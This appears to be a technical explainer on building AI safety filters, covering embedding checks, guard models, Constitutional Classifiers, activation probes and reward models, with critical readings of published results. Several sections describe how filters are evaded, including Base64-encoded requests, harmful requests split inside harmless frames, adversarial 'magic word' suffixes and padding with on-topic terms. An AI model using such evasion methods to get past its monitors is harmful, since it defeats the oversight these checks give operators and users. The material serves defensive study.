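Long texts are harder to check because averaging dilutes a short disallowed passage. We can roughly model a text's embedding as the rescaled average of its sentences' embeddings. A text with one disallowed sentence at (0.6, 0.8) and three harmless ones at (0.96, −0.28) then scores 0.79 in the toy mean check and passes. Scoring each sentence separately would catch the disallowed one, but each extra comparison adds another chance of a false positive. If the check wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless sentences and its errors are independent, it will flag about 2% of harmless twenty-sentence answers.

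### Choosing the examples and the threshold

The allowed examples need as much care as the disallowed ones. Embeddings tend to reflect a text's topic more strongly than its purpose. "I can't tell you whether to buy gold" will probably lie close to "You should buy gold", and so may a question about the bank's fees for storing gold. A classifier trained on investment tips and cake recipes would separate those two groups almost perfectly but learn nothing useful about telling investment advice from other texts about gold. The builder needs allowed texts on the same subject as the disallowed ones, preferably from the operator's own logs.

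*Semantic Screening Guardrails*, the documentation of a commercial gateway called AISIX, recommends writing disallowed examples in the languages that callers use. An encoder trained on many languages may place a translation near the original, but the operator has to test whether it does.

AISIX ships no default threshold because a similarity score is meaningful only for the embedding model that produced it. The documentation uses 0.47 in an example but states that this isn't a recommendation, because the value only separates two demonstration requests under one OpenAI embedding model. Its companion page, *Calibrate Semantic Screening Guardrails*, tells customers to score some texts they want to block and some they want to serve, then choose a threshold between those scores based on the trade-off between blocking too much and blocking too little.

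The bank's requirement of 90% recall and at most one wrong block in a thousand already sets the trade-off. The builder could score 10,000 allowed questions that were not used to build the check. A threshold between the tenth and eleventh highest scores blocks ten of them, or 0.1%. Ten is a small count, so the true rate could be from about 0.05% to 0.18%. The builder then scores a separate set of disallowed requests. If fewer than 90% reach the threshold, no threshold meets both parts of the requirement, and the bank needs better examples, a better encoder or a looser requirement.

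A common shortcut is to pick the threshold with the highest accuracy on a test set in which half the requests are disallowed. Disallowed requests are much rarer in real use, so this threshold will usually be far too low.

### How NeMo Guardrails uses nearest neighbours

Nvidia's NeMo Guardrails uses nearest-neighbour matching to work out what a user wants. *NeMo Guardrails* (Rebedea, Dinu and colleagues, 2023) calls the short label for a user's meaning a canonical form. A developer writes a few example messages for each form, along with a flow, which is a script for the conversation. The bank might define the form "ask for investment advice", give it examples such as "Which shares should I buy?", and attach a flow that ends in a fixed refusal.

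According to Nvidia's *Colang Architecture Guide*, the toolkit builds a prompt with the five stored examples closest to each new message, and the language model uses it to generate the message's canonical form. If that form has a flow, the toolkit follows it. Otherwise, the language model generates the next step.

By default, the embedding search only supplies hints and the language model makes the decision. The model may therefore recognise a request for advice even when the five examples are unhelpful. But if it generates a new label for the request, the refusal flow isn't triggered and the check misses the request. Rebedea and colleagues found that OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo produced a wide variety of labels even when given examples. They suggest matching its labels to the developer's by similarity instead of requiring an exact match.

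Rebedea and colleagues also tested the toolkit on a public set of banking questions with 77 kinds of request, and found that it needed at least three stored examples per form to perform well. That is encouraging for an operator with little data, but those questions came from people who wanted the system to understand them, and three examples are unlikely to stop someone who keeps rephrasing. The toolkit's jailbreak check prompts a language model for a verdict instead of using embeddings, and its developers advise against relying on the toolkit alone for safety.

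The survey *Safeguarding Large Language Models* (2024) says that the toolkit's effectiveness is closely tied to its nearest-neighbour step. This is especially true in an optional mode where the embeddings alone determine the form, which Nvidia's *Configuration File Reference* lists as off by default. In this mode, the developer sets a similarity threshold and can name a fallback for messages that don't reach it. Without a fallback, those messages go to the language model, as Nvidia's *nemo_microservices.types.shared_params.user_messages_config* explains. A fallback that leads to a refusal makes the bank's assistant turn away every unfamiliar message, while one that leads to a normal answer lets them all through.

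The default setup in Nvidia's *Embedding Search Providers* uses all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a small general-purpose model, as the encoder. It sets no similarity threshold, so the five closest examples go into the prompt no matter how little they resemble the message. The search compares the message with every stored example, which takes little compute when there are only a few hundred.

### Reflex-Guard and its 95.9% recall

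*Reflex-Guard* (Ahmed, Borsha and colleagues, August 2026) describes a complete embedding check with trained classifiers. The check decodes any encoded passages it finds in a prompt, embeds the result with bge-small-en-v1.5, an English encoder whose vectors have 384 numbers, and passes the vector to a classifier. The data consist of 15,568 harmful and 15,000 harmless prompts. The training set contains 13,000 harmful prompts from Anthropic's collection of attempts to make a model misbehave and 13,000 harmless ones from AlpacaEval, a set of ordinary instructions.

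The comparison covered seven classifiers at a threshold of 0.25. HistGradientBoosting, LightGBM and XGBoost build small decision trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of those before it. AdaBoost is an older method that works similarly, and a random forest combines the votes of trees trained separately.

| Classifier | Recall | Precision | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| HistGradientBoosting | 95.9% | 95.2% | 0.990 |
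| LightGBM | 95.8% | 95.1% | 0.990 |
| Random forest | 95.2% | 93.0% | 0.984 |
| Logistic regression | 94.7% | 93.6% | 0.984 |
| XGBoost | 94.3% | 94.0% | 0.985 |
| AdaBoost | 92.5% | 92.8% | 0.977 |
| Five nearest neighbours | 86.0% | 96.3% | 0.969 |

Logistic regression comes within about one percentage point of the best recall, which suggests that recall depends more on the encoder than on the classifier. A builder can reasonably start with the simplest classifier and use the time saved to work on the data.

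The best classifier's figures imply a false positive rate of about 5%, fifty times what the bank allows. If one prompt in a thousand were harmful, fewer than 2% of those it blocked would be harmful. Ahmed and colleagues suggest sending prompts that score near the threshold to a person or a slower model instead of blocking them.

The classifiers may not have learned to recognise harm at all. Every harmful training prompt came from one collection and every harmless one from another. People trying to provoke a chatbot write differently from people writing benchmark instructions, so a classifier could separate the two groups by length, tone or punctuation. The harmless test prompts also came from AlpacaEval, so the test can't rule this out. Drjulija's toxic and safe comments all came from Wikipedia, so that smaller experiment is more convincing on this point. A good test for Reflex-Guard would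 pair each harmful prompt with a harmless one on the same subject and in the same style.

Ahmed and colleagues say they guarded against this by taking their harmful test prompts from three other collections. But the published results don't fit the test set they describe, in which 56% of the prompts are harmful. For nearly every classifier in the table, the reported accuracy, precision and recall are consistent with each other only if about 51% were harmful, which is the share in the full data. A likely explanation is that the figures come from a random split of the full data. In that case, most of the harmful test prompts came from the same collection as the training prompts, and the 95.9% is weak evidence of performance on attacks from new sources.

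A random split would cause two further problems. The researchers expanded 100 of the harmful prompts to 800 by rewording them, so near copies could end up in both the training and test data. Another 800 harmful prompts were in Bengali, and the paper mentions no harmless Bengali ones. A classifier could get all of those right by treating Bengali as a sign of harm, but it would then flag harmless prompts from Bengali-speaking customers.

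#### Encoded and disguised prompts

The researchers rewrote 100 harmful prompts in Base64, a standard encoding that turns data into strings of letters, digits and a few symbols. The best classifier caught 7% of them without decoding and all of them when they were decoded first. The encoder can't capture the meaning of a Base64 string, so an embedding check, like a blocklist, tends to miss encoded requests unless they are decoded.

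The paper's rule for recognising encoded passages matches any four consecutive characters that Base64 could contain, so it would flag almost every English word of four letters or more. A usable detector needs a stricter rule, such as a minimum length and a test of whether the decoded result is readable text.

The classifier also caught all 60 harmful prompts that ended in machine-generated noise. At a threshold of 0.25, it caught none of another 60 prompts that split a harmful request into pieces inside a harmless-looking frame. At 0.03, it caught all of these, but the researchers chose that threshold after seeing the scores, so the result doesn't show that an operator would have known to use it.

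It is hard to tell whether that threshold would cause too many false positives, because the paper's figures conflict. The paper reports that none of the 2,000 harmless test prompts scored above 0.027, so a threshold of 0.03 would cause no false positives. But then a threshold of 0.25 would cause none either, and its precision would be 100%, not the reported 95.2%. The paper also reports that the disguised prompts mostly scored between 0.019 and 0.023, so a threshold of 0.03 would miss most of them. That range is probably wrong, since the disguised prompts' average score of 0.05 is consistent with the share caught at several other thresholds.

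Ahmed and colleagues propose using the lower threshold only when a prompt has a suspicious frame, such as a claim to be doing research. This reduces false positives for most users but concentrates them on real researchers and teachers, who have honest reasons to describe their work that way.

The abstract's speed claim also needs correcting. It pairs 95.9% recall with an "end-to-end" time of 37.6 milliseconds, but that time is for LightGBM and covers only the encoder and the classifier. HistGradientBoosting, which has the 95.9% recall, took 44.67 milliseconds for the same two steps, and its average for the whole pipeline is 52.87 milliseconds in one table and 69.81 in another. Few chat users would notice the difference. The paper compares these times with timings of slower guard models from earlier papers, measured on other hardware, so the size of the advantage is uncertain, although such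 a small encoder should certainly be faster.

### A topic filter for export-control questions

An embedding check can also block whatever is too far from a set of allowed examples. Rzepka, Muraji and Obayashi (2026), in *Evaluating Lightweight Embedding Guardrails for Cost-Effective Misalignment Mitigation*, built such a check for a Japanese assistant that answers questions about export controls, the rules on sending sensitive goods and technology abroad. They wanted to stop people from using the assistant's language model as a free general chatbot.

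The researchers had only 86 on-topic questions, all written by an expert, and added 86 off-topic ones from a Japanese safety benchmark. One version of the check refused a question if the cosine similarity between its embedding and the mean embedding of the on-topic questions fell below a threshold. The other used a support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that separates two groups with the flat boundary that leaves the widest gap on either side. They tried both versions with five embedding models.

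To test evasion, they put one to five random export-control terms in front of off-topic questions, using 34 questions left over from the first benchmark and 336 from another. They also translated the 34 into English to check whether filters trained only on Japanese still refused them. The table shows the share of off-topic questions each check refused. The columns on added terms use the 336 questions.

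| Embedding model | Mean, 1 term | Mean, 5 terms | SVM, 1 term | SVM, 5 terms | Mean, English | SVM, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| sentence-bert-base-ja-en | 78% | 20% | 89% | 57% | 79% | 97% |
| bert-base-japanese | 71% | 58% | 96% | 64% | 100% | 100% |
| multilingual-e5-large-instruct | 55% | 9% | 98% | 68% | 100% | 97% |
| bge-m3 | 71% | 29% | 97% | 70% | 82% | 97% |
| bge-multilingual-gemma2 | 99% | 100% | 98% | 51% | 100% | 100% |

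Rzepka and colleagues conclude that the mean-vector check is much more robust than the SVM, but their results support this for only one of the five embedding models, bge-multilingual-gemma2, which was also the slowest to run. With the other four, the SVM refused more of the 336 questions than the mean-vector check did, however many terms were added. On the smaller set, the SVM did worse only twice, both times with bert-base-japanese.

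Their explanation is that the mean marks the centre of the topic, so any extra words, even export-control terms, move a question away from it, whereas an attacker can move a question across a learned boundary. But on vectors of length one, a threshold on the cosine with a mean is also a flat boundary. The two checks put that boundary in different places, and the better place evidently depends on the embedding model.

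Even the 100% means little on its own, because Rzepka and colleagues don't report how many genuine export-control questions their checks refused. The mean check used the threshold that gave the highest accuracy on the training questions, so it presumably accepted most of those 86. But real questions about exports often contain many technical terms. If extra terms push an off-topic question away from the centre, they might do the same to a genuine question about laser parts.

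The translation results are open to a similar objection. With the Japanese-only model bert-base-japanese, both checks refused every English question, though the model can hardly have captured their meaning. Text in a foreign language looks unlike the Japanese on-topic questions, so a filter that blocks unfamiliar text will refuse it even when it is on topic. A check that blocks only text resembling disallowed examples would have the opposite problem, because a disallowed request in a language the encoder handles badly would look unfamiliar and pass.

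With 86 examples of each kind, most of the SVMs in the study refused over 95% of off-topic questions that contained a single export-control term. That may be enough against people who just want a free chatbot, but it isn't enough against someone willing to add five such terms.

### Why embeddings crowd together

If the embeddings of many unrelated sentences pointed evenly in all directions, they would cancel out and their mean would be close to zero. Ren, Sun and Liang (2025), in *Correcting Mean Bias in Text Embeddings*, averaged the embeddings of 100,000 Wikipedia sentences and found means that were far from zero for most of the 38 models they examined. Every embedding e therefore consists of a shared part and a part of its own:

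e = μ + ẽ

Here μ is the mean embedding and ẽ is the part specific to each text. Because the ẽ terms average to zero, the average cosine between two randomly chosen sentences equals the squared length of μ.

| Embedding model | Where it appears above | Length of the mean | Average cosine of two random sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| multilingual-e5-large-instruct | Export-control study | 0.85 | 0.72 |
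| bge-small-en-v1.5 | Reflex-Guard | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| all-MiniLM-L6-v2 | NeMo Guardrails default | 0.19 | 0.04 |

A cosine similarity of 0.6 is below average for multilingual-e5-large-instruct but indicates a strong resemblance for all-MiniLM-L6-v2, so a threshold chosen for one encoder won't work for another.

It also means that embeddings from some encoders differ little between texts. When the mean has length 0.85, the shared part accounts for 72% of the squared length of an average embedding, and differences between texts account for the remaining 28%. On-topic and off-topic questions then get similar scores, and a small shift can move a question across the threshold. That may be why the mean-vector check did so badly with multilingual-e5-large-instruct in the export-control study, although nobody has tested this directly. A linear classifier is less affected, because the shared part adds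 the same amount, w·μ, to every text's score, and training can cancel it by adjusting b.

The cause of the crowding is not settled. Ren and colleagues cite earlier work that attributes it to self-attention, the operation that combines information from different tokens, but they leave open whether the mean comes from a specific internal mechanism or from training. Language is not the main cause, since the mean for multilingual-e5-large-instruct changed direction by only 13 degrees when they recomputed it from ten languages instead of English alone.

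This unevenness is a security problem as well as a nuisance. Liang, Sun and colleagues (2025) found in *Jailbreaking LLMs' Safeguard with Universal Magic Words for Text Embedding Models* that short additions to a text could push the performance of embedding-based classifiers close to chance.

### Subtracting the mean

The repair needs no training. The builder estimates μ from a large sample of ordinary text, subtracts it from every embedding and scales the result back to length one:

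e′ = (e − μ) / ‖e − μ‖

In a collection of texts whose mean embedding is (0.8, 0, 0), two unrelated texts might have the embeddings (0.8, 0.6, 0) and (0.8, 0, 0.6). Their cosine is 0.64, all of which comes from the shared first number. Subtracting the mean leaves (0, 0.6, 0) and (0, 0, 0.6), which become (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) after rescaling. The cosine is now 0, as it should be for unrelated texts.

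Ren and colleagues prefer a variant that removes only the part of each embedding that lies along the direction of μ. Because the variant ignores the mean's length, errors in estimating that length do no harm. It gave clear gains on classification tasks for 29 of the 38 models and clear losses for none, but the gains were small. In a closer comparison of five models across many kinds of task, the variant changed average scores by between −0.05 and +0.69 percentage points, and the model with the smallest mean, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, did not benefit. The researchers also deliberately added models with large means to their sample, so a typical encoder may benefit less than these results suggest.

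Full whitening, a more aggressive correction that rescales the embeddings until they vary equally in every direction, lowered the average score of all five models, by up to 5.18 points. Some of the unevenness it removes evidently carries information about meaning.

The correction did much more against manipulated texts. Liang and colleagues tested it as plain subtraction and rescaling, with three kinds of classifier on one encoder, sentence-t5-base. It undid most or all of the damage from their additions and slightly improved the classifiers on unmodified text. But they had found those additions by studying the uncorrected embeddings. An attacker who knows about the correction could search again, and they report no test of that. Two of them also co-wrote the later three-author study of 38 models, so there is still little independent confirmation.

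The correction adds almost no computation, so it is worth trying on any encoder with a large mean. The builder should estimate the mean from text in the same form as the check will receive. Some encoders expect a written instruction before each text, and for multilingual-e5-large-instruct, an instruction to classify the text rotated the mean by about 30 degrees. The correction also changes every similarity score, so the builder must apply it to the stored examples too, retrain any classifier and choose a new threshold.

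## Larger classifiers and probes that read the model's own activations

An encoder compresses a text of any length into a fixed number of values, 384 in Reflex-Guard, without any information about the rule that the check will enforce. Subtracting the mean spreads the embeddings out, but neither that nor any classifier trained on them can recover the information lost in compression.

Embeddings lose some information about word order. An encoder that averaged one fixed vector per word would give "Sell your shares and keep your gold" and "Sell your gold and keep your shares" the same embedding. Modern encoders adjust each token's vector to the tokens around it, so the two embeddings differ, but probably only slightly, because the sentences have the same words and topic.

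For a chat assistant, losing context from earlier turns is usually worse. A customer might ask what the bank's gold fund charges and then type, "And is now a good time?" The embedding of the second message contains nothing about gold. Embedding the whole conversation would include the topic, but the rest of the text would dilute it. The embedding also contains nothing about who is asking.

Guard models and activation probes both keep more of this information. A guard model processes the full text, and the operator can add the earlier turns and a note that the user is a staff member. An activation probe uses vectors that the deployed model computed while processing the conversation. In both cases, the only evidence of who the user is comes from what the operator or the user puts into the text.

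### From fixed categories to written policies

Most guard models follow the pattern of Llama Guard, which Meta released in 2023. Meta fine-tuned a language model with seven billion parameters on labelled requests and answers, so that it generates a verdict instead of a reply. *REALGUARD* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that a later version, Llama Guard 3, generated an average of 3.1 tokens per verdict. That is enough for "safe", or for "unsafe" and the code of a harm category.

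A guard model trained on a fixed set of categories may miss harms outside them. *RSafe* (Zheng, Ji and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks how to download Netflix shows without paying. A model trained on categories such as violence could call this request safe because none of its categories covers copyright. The paper's guard model, also called RSafe, reasons step by step about a list of categories before giving its verdict. It was trained with one reward for following the required format and another for a correct verdict. The operator can replace the list at run time, and Zheng and colleagues report that this helps with categories absent from training.

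OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes two downloadable models that each take a written policy and a text as input and return a verdict with reasoning. The operator can change the policy by editing it, whereas an ordinary classifier learns its policy from thousands of labelled examples and needs new labels and new training when the policy changes.

The bank's policy might forbid recommendations to buy or sell an investment but allow explanations of products and refusals to advise. It would then explicitly allow the answer "I can't tell you whether to buy gold", which the blocklist wrongly blocked. If the bank obtained its licence to advise on pensions, it could add a sentence to the policy allowing that advice.

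The bank would still have to test whether the model applies the policy correctly. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports a test with several policies at once, in which the larger model got every label right for 46.3% of texts and the smaller one for 43.6%. This measure is harsh, since a model that was 93% accurate on each of ten policies, with independent errors, would get all ten right only 48% of the time.

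OpenAI built them from models that scored 32.5% and 32.1% on the same test, so the extra training added 12 to 14 percentage points. On two public test sets it added only 2.5 to 4.2 points, and the smaller model did as well as the larger one. The large gain may therefore be partly specific to OpenAI's own policies and labels.

OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of well-labeled examples can be more accurate than gpt-oss-safeguard, and warns that gpt-oss-safeguard can be slow and need a lot of computing power. With its internal version, OpenAI often runs a small, fast classifier first to pick out the texts worth checking, or checks texts while the conversation continues. Safety reasoning still used as much as 16% of total computing power in some recent launches.

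### Replacing written reasoning with hidden steps

Written reasoning is slow because a language model generates one token at a time, each requiring a pass through the whole model. GuardReasoner, a guard model with eight billion weights in its largest version, generates about 269 tokens of reasoning before its verdict. Liu and colleagues measured an average of 792 milliseconds per text.

RealGuard does the intermediate computation without generating words. On each pass, a language model's last layer produces a vector called the hidden state, which the model normally uses to choose the next token. RealGuard instead feeds that vector back in as the next input, repeating this until the model gives a high enough probability to a marker that ends the reasoning, or until it reaches a fixed limit. The 8-billion-weight version averaged 1.6 of these steps.

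Liu and colleagues started from GuardReasoner, which reasons in writing about whether the request is harmful, whether the answer refuses it, and whether the answer is harmful. They replaced these three parts one at a time with hidden steps, while still training the model to produce the remaining text and the correct verdicts.

*Robust and Efficient Guardrails with Latent Reasoning* (Sai, Wen and Chen, 2026) describes a similar model called CoLaGuard. It always takes six hidden steps, because about 80% of its 127,000 training examples had at most six steps of written reasoning. Language models learn to take token embeddings as input, so feeding back a raw hidden state can make them unstable. CoLaGuard therefore blends the hidden state with the embeddings of the most likely next tokens. In the paper's tests, it was 12.9 times as fast as GuardReasoner and used 22.4 times fewer tokens, with about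 the same average accuracy.

Both groups report accuracy as F1, which combines precision P and recall R:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The table shows results from Liu and colleagues for harmful requests, with F1 as a percentage. They processed eight texts at once, so the times don't show exactly how long a single user would wait.

| Guard model | Weights | Before the verdict | Request F1 | Time per text |
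|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 8 billion | Nothing | 68.80 | 29.00 ms |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen | 4 billion | Nothing | 76.55 or 83.71 | 54.26 ms |
| GuardReasoner | 8 billion | Written reasoning | 80.98 | 792.00 ms |
| CoLaGuard | 8 billion | Six hidden steps | 79.39 | 58.65 ms |
| RealGuard | 8 billion | 1.6 hidden steps on average | 82.82 | 56.83 ms |

RealGuard is slightly more accurate than GuardReasoner and about 14 times as fast, so writing out the reasoning is evidently not essential. It is less clear whether reasoning of any kind is essential. Qwen3Guard-Gen does none, and it has the highest score in the table under the looser of two methods for converting its labels into safe and unsafe. Under the stricter method, it scores below CoLaGuard.

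Part of the newer models' lead over Llama Guard 3 may also come from test data that resembles their training data. GuardReasoner, CoLaGuard and RealGuard were all trained on the same collection, compiled from four sources, and three of the five sets of requests that Sai and colleagues used for testing come from those sources. On the other two sets, Llama Guard 3 scored 98.9 and 79.7, ahead of CoLaGuard's 93.5 and 73.5 and GuardReasoner's 91.9 and 72.0.

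F1 also depends on how common harmful texts are in the test set, because precision depends on it. If half the texts were harmful, a guard model with precision and recall of 83% would wrongly flag 17% of the harmless ones, 170 times the bank's limit. These scores help to rank guard models, but they aren't enough to establish that any of the models could safely block ordinary traffic.

### Training guard models from a constitution

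Anthropic trains its Constitutional Classifiers on data generated from a written policy. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) call this policy a constitution. It lists permitted and restricted kinds of content in plain language. The constitution for chemical weapons permits explanations of high-school chemistry and restricts help with acquiring controlled chemicals.

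A language model without safety training generated requests in each category, then harmful and harmless answers to them. The researchers varied these texts by translating them, paraphrasing them and applying known jailbreak techniques. They also added machine-generated attacks and a pool of harmless texts, some from contractors. They trained two classifiers on this material, starting from Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models. One scores the request, and the other scores the answer after every token so that the system can stop it partway through.

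Sharma and colleagues tested the pair on 5,681 jailbreak attempts that used techniques absent from the classifiers' training. The system blocked over 95% of them, compared with 14% for the model alone. All the attempts pursued ten questions about chemical weapons, so the result is weak evidence about other subjects. They also used their jailbreak data to choose the thresholds, which may have inflated the result slightly.

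The classifiers increased computation by 23.7% and raised refusals on 5,000 ordinary conversations by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 conversations. Because that count is so small, the true increase could plausibly be about 0.2 to 0.6 points. An earlier prototype, which also covered biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, refused about 44% of traffic. With the improved training method, classifiers for that wider range of weapons still wrongly refused about 1.74%.

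For comparison, the researchers gave the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet written instructions instead of training it as a classifier. All three versions of the instructions they tried blocked fewer jailbreaks, added more refusals and needed more computing than the trained classifiers. This fits OpenAI's observation about classifiers with plenty of labelled data. The constitution is easy to edit, but changing a trained classifier's policy still means generating new data and training again.

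### How a probe scores text

When a language model processes text, each of its layers computes a vector, called an activation, for every token. A linear probe applies the embedding check's logistic regression to these activations, so x is now the activation at one token, from one layer or from several layers joined end to end. Training adjusts only the weights w and the constant b, not the deployed model. The activation at a token can reflect everything before it, including earlier turns and the operator's instructions. In the gold fund example, the activations at "And is now a good time?" may therefore encode that the question is about gold.

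The probe adds little computation because the deployed model produces the activations anyway. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that for a model with 46 layers and 4,096 numbers per activation, a probe on every layer needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate guard model with four billion weights needs about 8 billion, about 21,000 times as many. However, the deployed model has to process a bad request before the probe can flag it, so a probe can't save that computation as a check in front of the model can.

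A probe can also use written instructions. *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026) describes a system that adds a short classification instruction after the user's message, in a temporary copy of the model's stored computations. The probe reads the activations there, and the system then discards the addition. Earlier work by Tillman and Mossing found that such instructions improved safety monitoring on unfamiliar data.

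### Anthropic's probe and classifier combined

In the successor to Constitutional Classifiers, Cunningham and colleagues first replaced the separate input and output classifiers with the exchange classifier described earlier, which scores the answer together with the question. This increased the classifiers' compute by half, so they looked for ways to reduce it, and probes saved the most.

A linear probe was trained on activations from every layer of Claude Sonnet 4. The activations came from synthetic exchanges like those used for the guard models, with scores from a large classifier as labels. Using more than a quarter of the data didn't improve the probe.

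Each label applied to a whole exchange, although a harmful exchange may begin harmlessly. Suppose two training exchanges have the same opening and only one of them turns harmful. Ordinary training would push the probe's score for that opening towards 0.5. To avoid this, the researchers gave more weight to the tokens where the probe was most confident of harm:

weight at token t = exp(zₜ/τ) / (sum of exp(z/τ) over all scored tokens)

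In this formula, z is the score w·x + b averaged over 16 neighbouring tokens, which keeps one odd token from triggering a block. τ controls how strongly the weight concentrates on high scores, and the researchers set it to 1. If an exchange had just two scored tokens, with z = −4 in the opening and z = 2 in the harmful part, the opening would get about 0.2% of the weight, so training would hardly penalise the probe for scoring the opening as harmless. A confident false alarm in a harmless exchange gets a high weight and a heavy penalty.

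The probe missed harmful answers in about 1.4% of roughly 7,000 recorded jailbreak attempts. It did nearly as well as a guard model trained from Claude Haiku 4.5 when both were set to the same refusal rate on ordinary chats. But the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests, which matters to an operator with many chemists as users.

The probe and the guard model tended to make different mistakes, so averaging their scores worked better than using either alone. In the final system, the probe scores every exchange and passes about 5.5% of traffic to the guard model. The system then decides whether to block those exchanges using a weighted average of the two scores, with 55% of the weight on the probe and 45% on the guard model. Red teams, people hired to break the system, found one serious vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts.

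| System | Computing for the classifiers (first row = 100) | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.073% |
| One exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two exchange classifiers in sequence | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and guard model | 3.5 | 0.050% |

If the system in the first row still added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the deployed model, the system in the last row would add less than 1%. The paper's headline comparison of refusal rates, 0.05% against the 0.38% that Sharma and colleagues reported, exaggerates the improvement. In the researchers' own comparison, the older design had a refusal rate of 0.073%, so the reduction is about a third. The two systems without a probe had even lower refusal rates, so the benefit of the probe is that it reduces computing.

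The 0.050% figure comes from a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, ending on 1 January 2026. The researchers ran the system in the background and recorded what it would have refused.

### Google's probes for Gemini

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. These are harder to filter than requests about nerve agents, because security staff ask many of the same questions as attackers. The probes read one middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash and check what users send but not the model's answers. The training set had 3,175 examples: 1,928 short attack requests, 1,206 short harmless ones and 41 attacks spread over several turns.

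The simplest probe averages its score over all the tokens in a prompt, which causes the same dilution as averaging in an embedding. A harmful request of 50 tokens in a prompt of 900,000 contributes one part in 18,000 to the average. The researchers prefer a design that passes each activation through a small neural network, computes weighted averages over windows of ten tokens, and keeps the highest average. Adding a long harmless text therefore can't lower the score that a harmful passage produces.

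The table compares both probes with a guard model, which was Gemini 2.5 Flash itself with written instructions.

| Requests | Error | Averaging probe | Preferred probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, short | Wrongly flagged | 1.05% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless security questions | Wrongly flagged | 11.41% | 6.71% | 14.09% |
| Ordinary, very long | Wrongly flagged | 0.5% | 1.23% | 0.7% |
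| Short attacks | Missed | 13.69% | 8.58% | 8.58% |
| Attacks in very long prompts | Missed | 99.13% | 3.03% | 6.06% |
| Attacks over several turns | Missed | 63.32% | 26.25% | 13.51% |
| Attacks with known jailbreaks | Missed | 70.48% | 2.41% | 8.74% |
| Attacks rewritten as stories | Missed | 47.56% | 42.46% | 20.65% |

The averaging probe probably looks worse than it should. The researchers tuned their training for larger probes, and on other data their linear probe did much worse than ordinary logistic regression. But poor tuning doesn't explain why the averaging probe missed 99% of long attacks, since a more complex probe that also averaged over the whole prompt missed 88%.

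The preferred probe performs about as well as the guard model on several rows with less than a ten-thousandth of the computation. It is weakest against attacks spread over several turns and attacks rewritten as stories. Access to the deployed model's activations evidently doesn't guarantee that a probe will use the context well. Only 41 training examples had several turns, which may have been too few.

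A false positive rate of 0.7% on ordinary requests is also too high for direct blocking in most products. The researchers therefore combined the probe with a guard model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. The system uses the probe's verdict when its score is very low or very high and sends the rest to the guard model. Anthropic's version instead passes on every exchange that scores above a threshold, however high the score. Google's combination sent about 8% of requests to the guard model and had a lower overall error than either part alone, though the margins of error were wide. Google has since put probes for cyber misuse into its public Gemini products.

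### What the added accuracy requires

A probe needs access to the model's activations. A bank that uses a model through an API usually gets only text back, so it can run an embedding check or a guard model but not its own probe. It can build a probe if it runs an open model itself. Khatri, Prabhu and Neogi (2026), in *Safety Beyond the Interface*, trained small neural networks on activations from the open model Llama 3.1 8B and got F1 scores of 99%, 83% and 84% on three public test sets. The gap between the first score and the others is a good reason for an operator to test a probe on its own traffic.

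Probes are also hard to move between models. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) points out that probes depend on how a particular version of a model represents information, while filters that work on text are easier to reuse. If the bank replaces its assistant's model, it can keep its embedding check and guard model, but it should retest them. A probe must at least be retested after any update, and probably retrained if the model is a different one. Training on a few thousand short examples can take little compute, but it took 22 times as much when Google's researchers used very long prompts.

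A linear probe can show which tokens scored highest but not what about them suggested harm, whereas an embedding check can point to its nearest stored example. *GAVEL* (2026) tries to improve on probes by breaking activations into smaller, named elements and letting operators write rules over them, so that a detection includes information about what triggered it.

A guard model can explain its verdict in words, which are easy to read but not always reliable. OpenAI warns that gpt-oss-safeguard's reasoning can contain invented content, including language that doesn't match the policy it was given. RealGuard uses a second, smaller model to generate explanations on request, adding about 245 milliseconds. A language model rated up to 87.73% of these explanations acceptable. But the smaller model also receives the conversation, so it could write a sensible explanation that has little to do with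 how RealGuard reached its verdict. When a customer complains, the bank should compare the blocked text with the policy itself and not rely on the explanation alone.

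## Training refusals with human feedback and where they break

Training with human feedback changes the assistant's answer, whereas a guard model or a probe can only decide whether the customer receives it. The bank's assistant can therefore be trained to decline to recommend gold and still explain what the gold fund charges. How reliably it declines depends on what the annotators preferred and how far the training moved the model from its starting point.

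### From a labelling policy to a reward model

The developer first writes a labelling policy for how annotators should choose between two answers. Under the bank's policy, annotators might always prefer an answer that doesn't recommend an investment to one that does, and choose the more useful answer when neither recommends one. The second rule is needed because if annotators prefer every refusal to every answer that mentions gold, the model will learn to refuse questions about the fund's charges.

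Developers usually first put the model through supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which it learns to imitate good answers that people have written. The fine-tuned model then generates the answers that annotators compare. OpenAI used these comparisons to train a reward model for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. The company's paper *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how researchers removed the fine-tuned model's final layer, which produces words, and trained the rest to produce a single number, the reward, for each prompt and answer.

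Write r(a) for the reward of answer a. The reward model assumes that annotators choose between answers a and b with this probability:

P(a preferred to b) = sigmoid(r(a) − r(b)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

If two answers have equal rewards, the formula predicts that annotators will choose each one half the time. If a refusal's reward is 1.5 higher than an investment tip's, it predicts that they will choose the refusal about 82% of the time. Training adjusts the reward model to make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible by minimising −log P for each choice, where P is the predicted probability of that choice. In this example, −log P is 0.20 if the annotator picks the refusal and 1.70 if the annotator picks the tip.

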